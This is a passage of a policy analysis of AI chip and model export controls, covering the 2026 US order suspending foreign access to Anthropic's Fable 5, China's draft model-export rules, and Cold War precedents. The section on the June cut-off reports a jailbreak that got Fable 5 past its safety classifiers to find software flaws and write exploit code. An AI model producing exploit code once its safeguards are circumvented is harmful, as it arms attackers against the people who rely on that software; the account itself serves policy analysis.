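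The lease in the example comes to about 32 million TPP, more than two and a half times the limit. If it began before the rule came out, the Malaysian company has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An American-owned competitor in Malaysia could import its chips without the country licence, but would need permission for the same lease.

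The company may also have to worry about its past arrangements. Morrison Foerster's lawyers say BIS makes "contestable" claims in the new rule about the legal status of similar earlier arrangements. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would reasonably have thought it was acting lawfully.

### Five reversals in eighteen months

Some of these changes were ordinary updates. Chips got faster, buyers found gaps, and BIS closed some of them. A reversal is different, because the government withdraws, suspends or loosens something it recently imposed, or brings back something it recently dropped. By that definition there were at least five between May 2025 and November 2026:

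- In May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, four months after publishing it.
- Later in 2025 Washington loosened its restriction on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, which it had restricted only that April.
- In November 2025 BIS suspended until 9 November 2026 a rule that it had issued six weeks earlier, as the Federal Register (2025) records. The rule had extended trade restrictions to companies that blacklisted firms own.
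- In January 2026 BIS opened case-by-case review for H200s going to China.
- In November 2026 it brought back licences for five countries that had needed them only under the Diffusion Rule.

The count depends on the definition. It would be four without the blacklist rule, which covers much more than AI chips, and six if the change of position on remote access were included.

Morrison Foerster describes the period more favourably, as a steady expansion of controls on China "albeit in fits and starts". This is mostly right about China's access to the very best chips. Close allies such as Japan and Britain have also had easy access throughout. So the United States has met the condition of keeping to its own tiers fairly well at the top of the ranking and tolerably well at the bottom.

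The ranking fails to give countries in the middle stable rules. In less than two years, US policy on Malaysia went from a national cap that never took effect, to no cap or licence requirement, to a licence requirement. A lender deciding whether to finance a data centre there needs to know what chips the owner can buy in 2028, and this record gives no basis for predicting that. Even specialists at CSIS guessed wrong in early 2025, when they thought the Trump administration was more likely than not to keep the Diffusion Rule and expand it.

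Some of these reversals were good decisions when considered individually. For example, dropping the Diffusion Rule pleased friendly governments that the rule had angered. But a country that gets better terms without warning also risks losing them suddenly.

The way Washington made the latest rule adds to the uncertainty. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Foreign governments that had learned to anticipate BIS's decisions now have to follow several other parts of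 the administration as well.

### Chip legislation in Congress

A law would be harder to undo than a BIS rule, and Congress is close to passing one. In July 2026 legislators moved three chip bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). Senator Tim Scott, the last person whose approval the bills needed, agreed on 3 December to include them.

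Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post* and Bloomberg, reports that negotiators released the final text of the US defence bill on 8 December, with all three bills on chip exports to China in it. The text was due before the House Rules Committee the next day and then needed final votes in both chambers, so none of it was law as of 9 December 2026.

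According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series, which includes the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes it will deny export licenses for these chips, so the act would mainly stop the administration from reversing that policy, as it did with the H200. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

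The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip chips with a way to check whether they have been diverted. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among methods such as location checks and periodic audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a year is too long to wait and that a company expecting a periodic audit can hide the evidence beforehand. The point about audits is a good one, though the department could make them unannounced.

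A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, deals with rented compute. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and the Senate has its own version. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that BIS needs the Act because its present authority does not clearly extend to computing power rented through the cloud. BIS has partly avoided this problem by regulating the supply of chips to a data centre instead of the rental itself. But an operator that already has its chips and signs a new customer might argue in court that it has exported nothing.

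Even with these measures, Malaysia would not know how many chips it can expect. The ban in the defence bill would make China's place in the ranking legally harder to change, but BIS could still move the countries in the middle up or down by issuing another rule.

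## Who may use the strongest models

Chip licences determine who can run AI on their own hardware, but most people and companies use models that run on somebody else's chips. Until 2026, access to those models was almost entirely up to the companies that made them. In June 2026, the US government ordered a company to stop foreigners from using two models, and in October China proposed export controls on its most powerful models.

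### Service, hosted copy, weights

People who use a model as a service send requests to computers that the developer controls. They do this through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The developer keeps the weights and can close an account, replace the model, refuse certain requests or record all of them. A government with authority over the developer can order it to do any of these things.

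A customer can also run an open-weight model on chips rented from a cloud company. If a firm runs Alibaba's Qwen on rented servers in Frankfurt and the cloud company drops it as a customer, the firm can copy the weights to another host and keep using the model. Customers who use a closed model through a cloud company, such as Anthropic's Claude on Amazon, Google or Microsoft, never receive the weights, so either the developer or the cloud company can cut off their access.

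Someone who holds the weights and owns the chips has the most independence and the highest costs. A model with two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about two terabytes if each number occupies one byte. The weights would fit on a portable hard drive, but loading them to run the model would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips, leaving none for answering requests.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | What the developer can withdraw | What a government can withdraw |
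|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Developer | Access, immediately | Access, through the developer |
| Closed model through a cloud company | Developer or cloud company | Access, immediately | Access, through either company |
| Open weights on rented chips | User | Later versions | The rented chips, through the cloud company |
| Weights on the user's own chips | User | Later versions | Later versions and replacement chips |

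### The June 2026 cut-off

In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners only. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) explains that the company kept the model from the public because of its abilities in cybersecurity. A model that finds flaws in software is as useful to people who want to break in as it is to those who have to repair the flaws. Releasing it to defenders first gives them some time to make repairs.

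On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity, and Fable 5 went to everybody. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both versions share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like part of an attack. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

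Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

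Little is publicly known about the order's legal basis. Anthropic reported that the government cited "national security authorities" without detailing its concern, and Fortune (2026) identified the powers as the Commerce Department's national-security export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which probably explains why the order covered Anthropic's own staff.

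The order is harder to reconcile with the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 that exempted computing power supplied over a network. The two positions may be compatible, because a model is more than raw computing power. But Anthropic complied and Washington lifted the order after 18 days, so a court had little time to consider the question.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

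If these results are right, foreigners could still get elsewhere almost everything that the order denied them. The results come from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion, though other researchers could repeat the tests. The government may also have known something that it did not put in the letter.

Access came back in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

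Anthropic also promised the government that it would give official testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It will report significant jailbreaks quickly and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

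### Access after the order

After the order, Anthropic again offered Fable 5 to everybody and kept Mythos 5 for approved organisations. Both versions use the same weights. A user's access depends on which filters Anthropic runs and whether it has approved the user's organisation, and Anthropic can change either without altering the model.

Nationality also affected how soon users got Mythos 5 back. When some American organisations regained it in June, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other domestic partners and its foreign ones. Fable 5, by contrast, returned to American and foreign users on the same day.

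OpenAI soon faced something similar. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that the White House asked the company to delay a broad launch of GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI decided to release it in stages. This was apparently a request, without a published order. OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse because it had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight.

Part of the problem is that nobody has agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should step in. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would score each jailbreak on four things:

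- how much it adds to what existing tools can do,
- how many kinds of attack it helps with,
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack,
- how easily someone else could find it.

The Amazon finding shows why a scale may not end the arguments. By Anthropic's account, it added nothing to existing tools and was narrow, so it would score low on the first two criteria. But the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which takes hardly any skill. An official who cared most about ease of use could see the same scores and still want to act.

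### China's draft controls on exporting models

By July, Chinese officials had discussed with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes a narrower idea, under which foreigners could no longer download some model weights but could still use the models as services. The October proposal is much closer to this narrower idea.

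On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry issued *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 40, 23 are in AI and the rest are in solar power and biomedicine. Exporters would not be able to sell a prohibited technology abroad and would need a licence to sell a restricted one. A translation of the 2025 edition by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the catalogue's codes end in J for prohibited technologies and X for restricted ones.

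Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) translates the technical limits in the draft's annex. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it,
- it has at least two trillion parameters,
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The training threshold is the same as in California's SB 53. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running at 40% of its top speed would reach it in about five months. The two size limits will catch more models as developers train larger ones, unless the ministries raise the limits. But a model can drop out of the top ten, so a developer with a small but excellent model could wait until ten better ones existed and then export it without a licence. The wait would probably be short, given how often new models appear. The ranking test would also lead to arguments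 about which rankings count.

The draft also restricts the know-how for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced agent systems that can run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools. AI that helps find software flaws would need an export licence. AI that writes and mutates malicious code would be banned from export, as would models trained on what China classes as core data. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists agents that serve national defence, core government work and critical information infrastructure among the proposed bans.

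The exemptions matter at least as much as the limits. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a foreigner uses a model through an API, the weights do not move, so the controls on exporting models do not apply. The table shows how the draft would treat a Chinese developer whose model meets one of the three tests.

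| What the developer does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on foreign customers' devices | Outside the controls |
| Leaves up weights that it has already published | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
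| Installs the model on a foreign bank's servers | Licence |

The last case looks strange next to the fourth. A developer would get an automatic licence to publish the weights, but would have to apply in the ordinary way to install them for one bank. Once the weights were public, the bank could download them, so the ordinary licence would mainly affect models that Chinese companies decide not to publish.

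How much the draft restricts open models depends on whether automatic licences really are automatic. The spokesperson said approval would come more or less on filing. If so, downloads of Chinese models will continue much as before, and the ministry will know more about who is exporting what. But officials could begin to examine applications more closely without designing a new system. The licences would therefore give Beijing a convenient way to block new model weights, though it could not recall weights already released.

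Companies already have to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to a foreigner, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. This duty took effect on 16 October and includes deals that were already under way. Companies have to work out for themselves whether their technology is on the list. When they register, they have to give the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price.

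*China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites a social media account affiliated with state television, which reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day. So the new system has not stopped open releases, at least from these two companies.

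The comment period ended on 15 November. The ministries had not published a final catalogue by late October, and it is unclear what they have done with the draft since. The registration duty continues until a final version takes effect.

### Two governments, two lines

In June, the US government cut off foreigners' access to a service, whereas China's government proposed in October to leave services alone and control who can possess the technology behind them. The difference partly reflects what each country's companies offer. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their best models, so a government that wants to keep those models from foreigners has to restrict the service. Many of China's strongest models are released as downloads, and their makers have no control over a copy once someone has downloaded it.

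The United States once had a written rule on model weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. The Chinese draft is more detailed than anything the US government has published about access to models as a service. A foreign company can use the draft's three tests to guess fairly well which Chinese models would need a licence, but no published American rule would have let anyone predict that Fable 5 would be unavailable on 13 June.

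Beijing's exemption for services favours the form of access that is easiest to withdraw. A foreign ministry that uses a Chinese model through an API depends on a company that must obey Beijing, just as Fable 5's foreign users depended on a company that had to obey Washington. There is no sign that Beijing plans to cut off foreign users, but it would have more power to do so if the draft moved customers from downloads to services.

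The draft may also create a favoured tier for WAICO members. The spokesperson promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that members need for training, sharing technology and writing common rules. The promise does not entitle them to any particular technology. But if the final catalogue includes easier licences for members, they will have a concrete benefit that Pax Silica's members do not yet have for American chips.

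### Protection against attacks and the cost to trust

The security argument for restricting access is strongest for model weights. A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, improve its classifiers and close an attacker's account. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers, which are separate programs, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. Nobody can recall published weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. China's ministry also makes a version of this argument, and warns that groups outside any government's control could use AI-written malware against critical infrastructure.

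For services, the argument depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If so, restricting it denies attackers a real advantage until an equivalent is freely available. But Axios reported around the same time that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models on cybersecurity. The evaluations may have used different tasks or older American models. If they are right, a foreign attacker cut off by Washington can switch to a Chinese model, while a foreign hospital that relied on the American one for defence has to find a replacement.

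The case against the June order is that allies learned from it not to depend on American models. President Macron's complaint at the G7 summit fits this, and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting the best models would endanger the American lead. The direct harm was small, because customers lost a model they had had for only three days and could go back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. But foreign governments were alarmed by how easily Washington had acted, without notice or a published standard, against a product that its own ally had no part in regulating.

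It is much less certain that foreign users then changed suppliers because of the order. Axios reports a surge in the use of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, but links the surge to efforts to cut costs. The trend is also older than the order. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, December 2025) had already said that widespread adoption of Chinese open-weight models might change which countries rely on which suppliers.

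Comparing American and foreign customers would give a better answer. Both groups lost Fable 5 at the same time, and both could save money with Chinese models, but only foreign customers had reason to fear that they were the target. If the order itself damaged trust, foreign companies should have moved away from American models after 12 June faster than American companies did. Allied governments' contracts would also help show this, particularly if those governments began to demand a copy of the weights or a tested replacement from another supplier.

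### How far companies still decide

In April Anthropic itself decided who could use its most capable model, which fits Weymouth's account of firms that govern access by contract. By the end of June it had obeyed an order to shut down two models, waited for the government to approve a list of customers and promised officials an early look at future models. The government had also influenced the release of GPT-5.6 just by asking. Control over access had shifted a long way towards the government in under three months, without any new law from Congress.

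Companies still make most of the detailed decisions. They design the classifiers, vet applicants and decide which ordinary requests to refuse, and officials rely on them for much of the technical evidence. Chinese companies have some influence too, since the commerce ministry says it consulted the main ones before it published the draft. But either government can control access to a model if it has authority over the company that runs it.

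Anthropic wants a law that lets officials block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. It argues that the standard applied in June would stop every developer from releasing new models. Some investors also say they would accept regulation if they knew what the rules were. A statute like the Senate's draft could make the government's use of this power more predictable, but it would also make the power permanent.

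The order might have lasted longer if it had affected only foreigners. Because Anthropic could not tell who was a foreigner, American companies also lost access to Fable 5, and Washington faced complaints from them as well as from foreigners. If developers learn to verify nationality reliably, a future order would spare their American customers, but it would also be much easier for Washington to cut off everyone else.

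## Earlier ranked access to computers, strategic goods and nuclear technology

The United States ranked countries for access to technology long before AI chips or models existed. From 1949 to 1994, it and its allies ran a joint embargo on communist states through a committee called CoCom. In 1996, the United States sorted the world into four tiers for exports of powerful computers, a scheme that closely resembles the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025. A nuclear treaty has also ranked countries since 1970, allowing five states to keep nuclear weapons and prohibiting all other members from having them. CoCom lasted more than four decades and the treaty is still in force, but the computer tiers had stopped working within five years.

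### CoCom's unanimous committee

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in January 1950 and eventually had 17 members (most of NATO, plus Japan and Australia). It was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson, 1999) describes a staff of about 20 and weekly meetings in a basement room in an annex of the American embassy.

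Members agreed on three lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with possible military uses. The industrial list caused most of the arguments, because it included computers and jet engines that civilians also wanted. To sell an embargoed item to the Soviet bloc, a company needed an exception approved by every member. In 1977 the committee handled 1,087 requests and rejected 31, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). The United States, the strictest member, had objected to 30 of those 31. But it also submitted more than a third of the requests, probably because American firms made the computers that Eastern buyers wanted most.

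At first Washington could use aid to put pressure on its allies. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. By 1955 that trade was worth more than the aid. American law allowed Washington to stop aid to any country that sold banned goods, but Washington never did so. Members stayed in CoCom after the aid declined because they thought CoCom was useful. Some West German officials, for example, believed that Japan would be less careful about its exports without it.

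It is hard to say how well the embargo worked. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) cite his estimate in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares the embargo with today's chip controls. They put more weight on the Soviet economy, which could not make good use of foreign technology even when Soviet agents obtained it. If they are right, CoCom's record overstates how well embargoes work, because the Soviet Union was unusually bad at catching up.

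### Why members cheated

A company that broke the embargo kept the profit, while the military harm fell on the whole alliance. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes the most notorious example. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, sold four computerised milling machines to a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links. The two-storey machines could shape a ship's propeller by moving along nine axes at once. CoCom banned the sale of machines with three or more axes, so Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that these had two. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controllers and told its government that they were for less sophisticated equipment. Toshiba Machine sold four more machines in 1983, disguised as drilling equipment.

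The Soviet navy wanted propellers that would make its submarines quieter and harder to track. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion, so the actual figure is very uncertain. Two accounts of how the sales came to light also conflict, though neither involves routine inspection. In one, an employee of the trading company that arranged the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and then contacted CoCom. In the other, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

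Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more. The two sales had brought in about $28 million. Even if all of that had been profit, the company could have expected to lose money on the sales if the chance of detection was above roughly 28%, so the people who arranged them presumably thought the risk was lower.

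Governments also had complaints. American officials took so long over exception requests that some allies suspected them of holding up foreign companies to help American ones. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that members would block a rival's sale until they could make the same product themselves. American decisions were also unpredictable. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, then changed his mind in April 1979. The contract eventually went to a French firm.

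Lind and Mastanduno argue that controls also tend to expand, which makes them harder to enforce and gives members more reason to defect. CoCom's embargo list did grow around the Korean War, from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952. But it had shrunk to 170 by August 1954 and stood at 149 in 1976. Item counts are a crude measure of expansion, since one broad item can cover more than ten narrow ones do. From the late 1970s, the Pentagon did push to extend controls to manufacturing know-how as well as products.

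### How CoCom ended

In November 1993 the members agreed to dissolve CoCom, and it closed the following March. The Soviet Union's collapse is the obvious reason, though NATO lost the same enemy and survived. Lipson adds that governments worried about losing sales in a more global economy, that many thought the United States had too much influence over the committee, and that Washington had come to believe the embargo was slowing Russia's conversion of arms factories to civilian work.

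The replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in July 1996 with 33 states, including Russia. Its members share lists of sensitive goods and exchange information about sales, but each decides for itself what to export, and none can veto another's sale. The negotiations had stalled for months over Russian contracts to sell submarines and tanks to Iran. Governments could still agree on which goods were dangerous, but no longer on which countries should have the least access to them.

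### Four tiers for computers

The United States and Japan made nearly all the world's supercomputers in the 1980s, and from 1984 they coordinated their exports. In the early 1990s they defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The United States wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, but Japan would accept only 1,500.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration introduced four tiers of countries for exports of high-performance computers. Officials placed each country according to factors such as its weapons programmes, export controls, risk of diversion, relations with Washington and record on earlier licences. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes the resulting tiers.

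| Tier | Countries | Rule in January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia, New Zealand | No licence |
| 2 | South America, South-East Asia, South Africa, part of Eastern Europe | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Near-total ban |

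The limits did not stay there for long.

| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 30,000 or 33,000 (McLoughlin and Fergusson give both) | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Tier merged with tier 1 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers in tier 3 rose to 6,500 MTOPS in 1999, and from August 2000 military and civilian buyers had the same limit. The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. A typical new desktop computer in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rule. A single Nvidia H100 performs about 5,000 times as many operations a second as the 2002 limit allowed, though on numbers with fewer bits.

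Officials based these limits mainly on what computer companies were about to sell. In August 2000 the industry expected eight-processor machines of about 26,000 MTOPS to be common within months, and the White House chose a limit of 28,000. The law required it to consider every military use of computers up to the new limit. A government-sponsored study had identified 172 such uses, but the White House's report covered 22.

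### What makes a computer controllable

The 1996 limits drew heavily on a Stanford study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that controls on computers make sense only if three premises hold: some important military problems require powerful computers, hostile countries have the skills to work on such problems, and the computers have features that let governments control them. The last premise concerns controllability, or how far governments can in practice keep a technology from a determined buyer.

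Supercomputers of the early 1980s were easy to control because they were large, expensive and few in number. Computers get harder to control as they become smaller, sell in greater numbers, pass through more dealers and become easier to upgrade. They also get harder to control as they age. Goodman and his colleagues assumed that a computer's market matures within about two years of its launch. By then the first owners are replacing their machines, and the manufacturer may not know where the old ones go.

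The study turned this reasoning into a method for choosing a limit:

1. Find the fastest computers that governments cannot realistically control. This is the lower bound, and a licence requirement below it burdens honest exporters without stopping anyone else.
2. Find the least demanding military uses that need something faster. This is the upper bound, because a limit above it would release the computers those uses require.
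3. Set the limit between the two.

In mid-1995 the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research uses began at about 7,000, and a group of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance, began at about 10,000, so a limit of 6,000 would have protected both. But Goodman and his colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. By then uncontrollable computers would be fast enough for the easier tasks in both groups, and only the harder ones would still justify a limit. In a 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged the controls still viable but much weaker than before.

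The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, objected in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence for its claim that computers below the lower bound were uncontrollable. The study had suggested, for instance, that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand. GAO also found that American companies dominated the market, that their few foreign competitors faced similar controls, and that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from anyone else. The Commerce Department replied that this kind of "foreign availability" was an outdated Cold War concept.

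GAO and the Stanford researchers were partly answering different questions. GAO asked whether another country would sell the same machines, while the researchers asked whether American companies could keep track of their own. The study's numbers involved a good deal of guesswork, as GAO said, but American computers were already getting past export controls. Seventeen reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine. A Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence. Having few suppliers is therefore not enough to control access if each supplier sells through dealers it cannot supervise.

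### How ordinary computers got past the limit

A more basic flaw in the tiers was that the rules measured one machine at a time. Someone in a tier 3 country could buy many computers below the limit, connect them with ordinary network equipment and divide a calculation among them, which is called clustering. The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so about twenty of them had a combined theoretical speed of 70,000. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of about that speed from readily available parts. The limit for tier 3 was then 28,000. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, also had a cluster.

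Clustering had once been harder. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a joint American and Russian paper, noted that tens or hundreds of processors would fit in a suitcase. It added that the hardware was nearly worthless without the right software, and that Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on the software for its parallel computers. By 2000, officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, believed that engineers in many countries, including China and India, could build clusters, though running one was still harder than building it.

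The government could hardly respond by controlling the parts, since office computers used the same ones. Some experts proposed restricting network switches and cables instead, but critics pointed out that these were cheap and available from other countries.

Inspections did little to help, because American officials who visited a buyer could confirm that a computer was where it should be but could not easily find out what it was doing. China refused such visits until 1998, and by January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700. Officials also saw fewer sales in advance, because higher limits meant fewer applications. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997.

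In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls, but he kept them because a 1997 law required him to. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) describes a tier system still in use, with a new unit of measurement. Congress had made the tiers hard to remove but had not made them effective, and the chip bills in the 2026 defence legislation could have the same result if the technology advances beyond them.

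### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Its more than 180 other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV gives them a right to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

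The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to acquire them. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. At first, inspectors concentrated on declared sites, which left a serious gap. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997 the agency has offered members a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and more information.

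In 1974 India, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing on conditions for selling nuclear equipment.

Several states acquired nuclear weapons despite these controls. Pakistan and Israel, like India, never joined the treaty. Pakistan's programme used centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the ones they had inherited from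 the Soviet Union. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but the actual number stayed far lower. The treaty only partly explains this, because some countries relied on American protection and many never wanted a bomb.

The five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have only partly kept their side of the bargain. American and Russian arsenals are much smaller than in the 1980s, but none of the five is close to disarming. In 2008 Washington persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from a central rule. This gave India, which had refused to sign the treaty, much of the civilian nuclear trade that other countries had received in return for forgoing nuclear weapons, but the treaty survived. Ford (2022), in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, calls the controls on weapons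 of mass destruction "still viable" but judges those on advanced conventional weapons unfit for their purpose.

### Four conditions, applied to AI chips

Four conditions account for much of the difference between these systems.

| Condition | CoCom | Computer tiers | Nuclear treaty | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Mostly | Few makers, many dealers | Yes | Yes |
| Slow technical change | No, for electronics | No | Yes | No |
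| A benefit for the excluded | No | Only rising limits | Civilian technology and a promise of disarmament | Very little |
| Inspection | Hardly any | Weak | Yes, stronger since 1997 | Weak |

AI chips are easier to control because they have few suppliers. CoCom never had a chokepoint as narrow as ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. Today's rules also avoid the mistake that ruined the computer tiers. They apply to the chip itself, so linking chips together does not remove the need for a licence. Developers can still combine many chips that fall below the limit, as DeepSeek once did, but this is a weaker version of the earlier problem.

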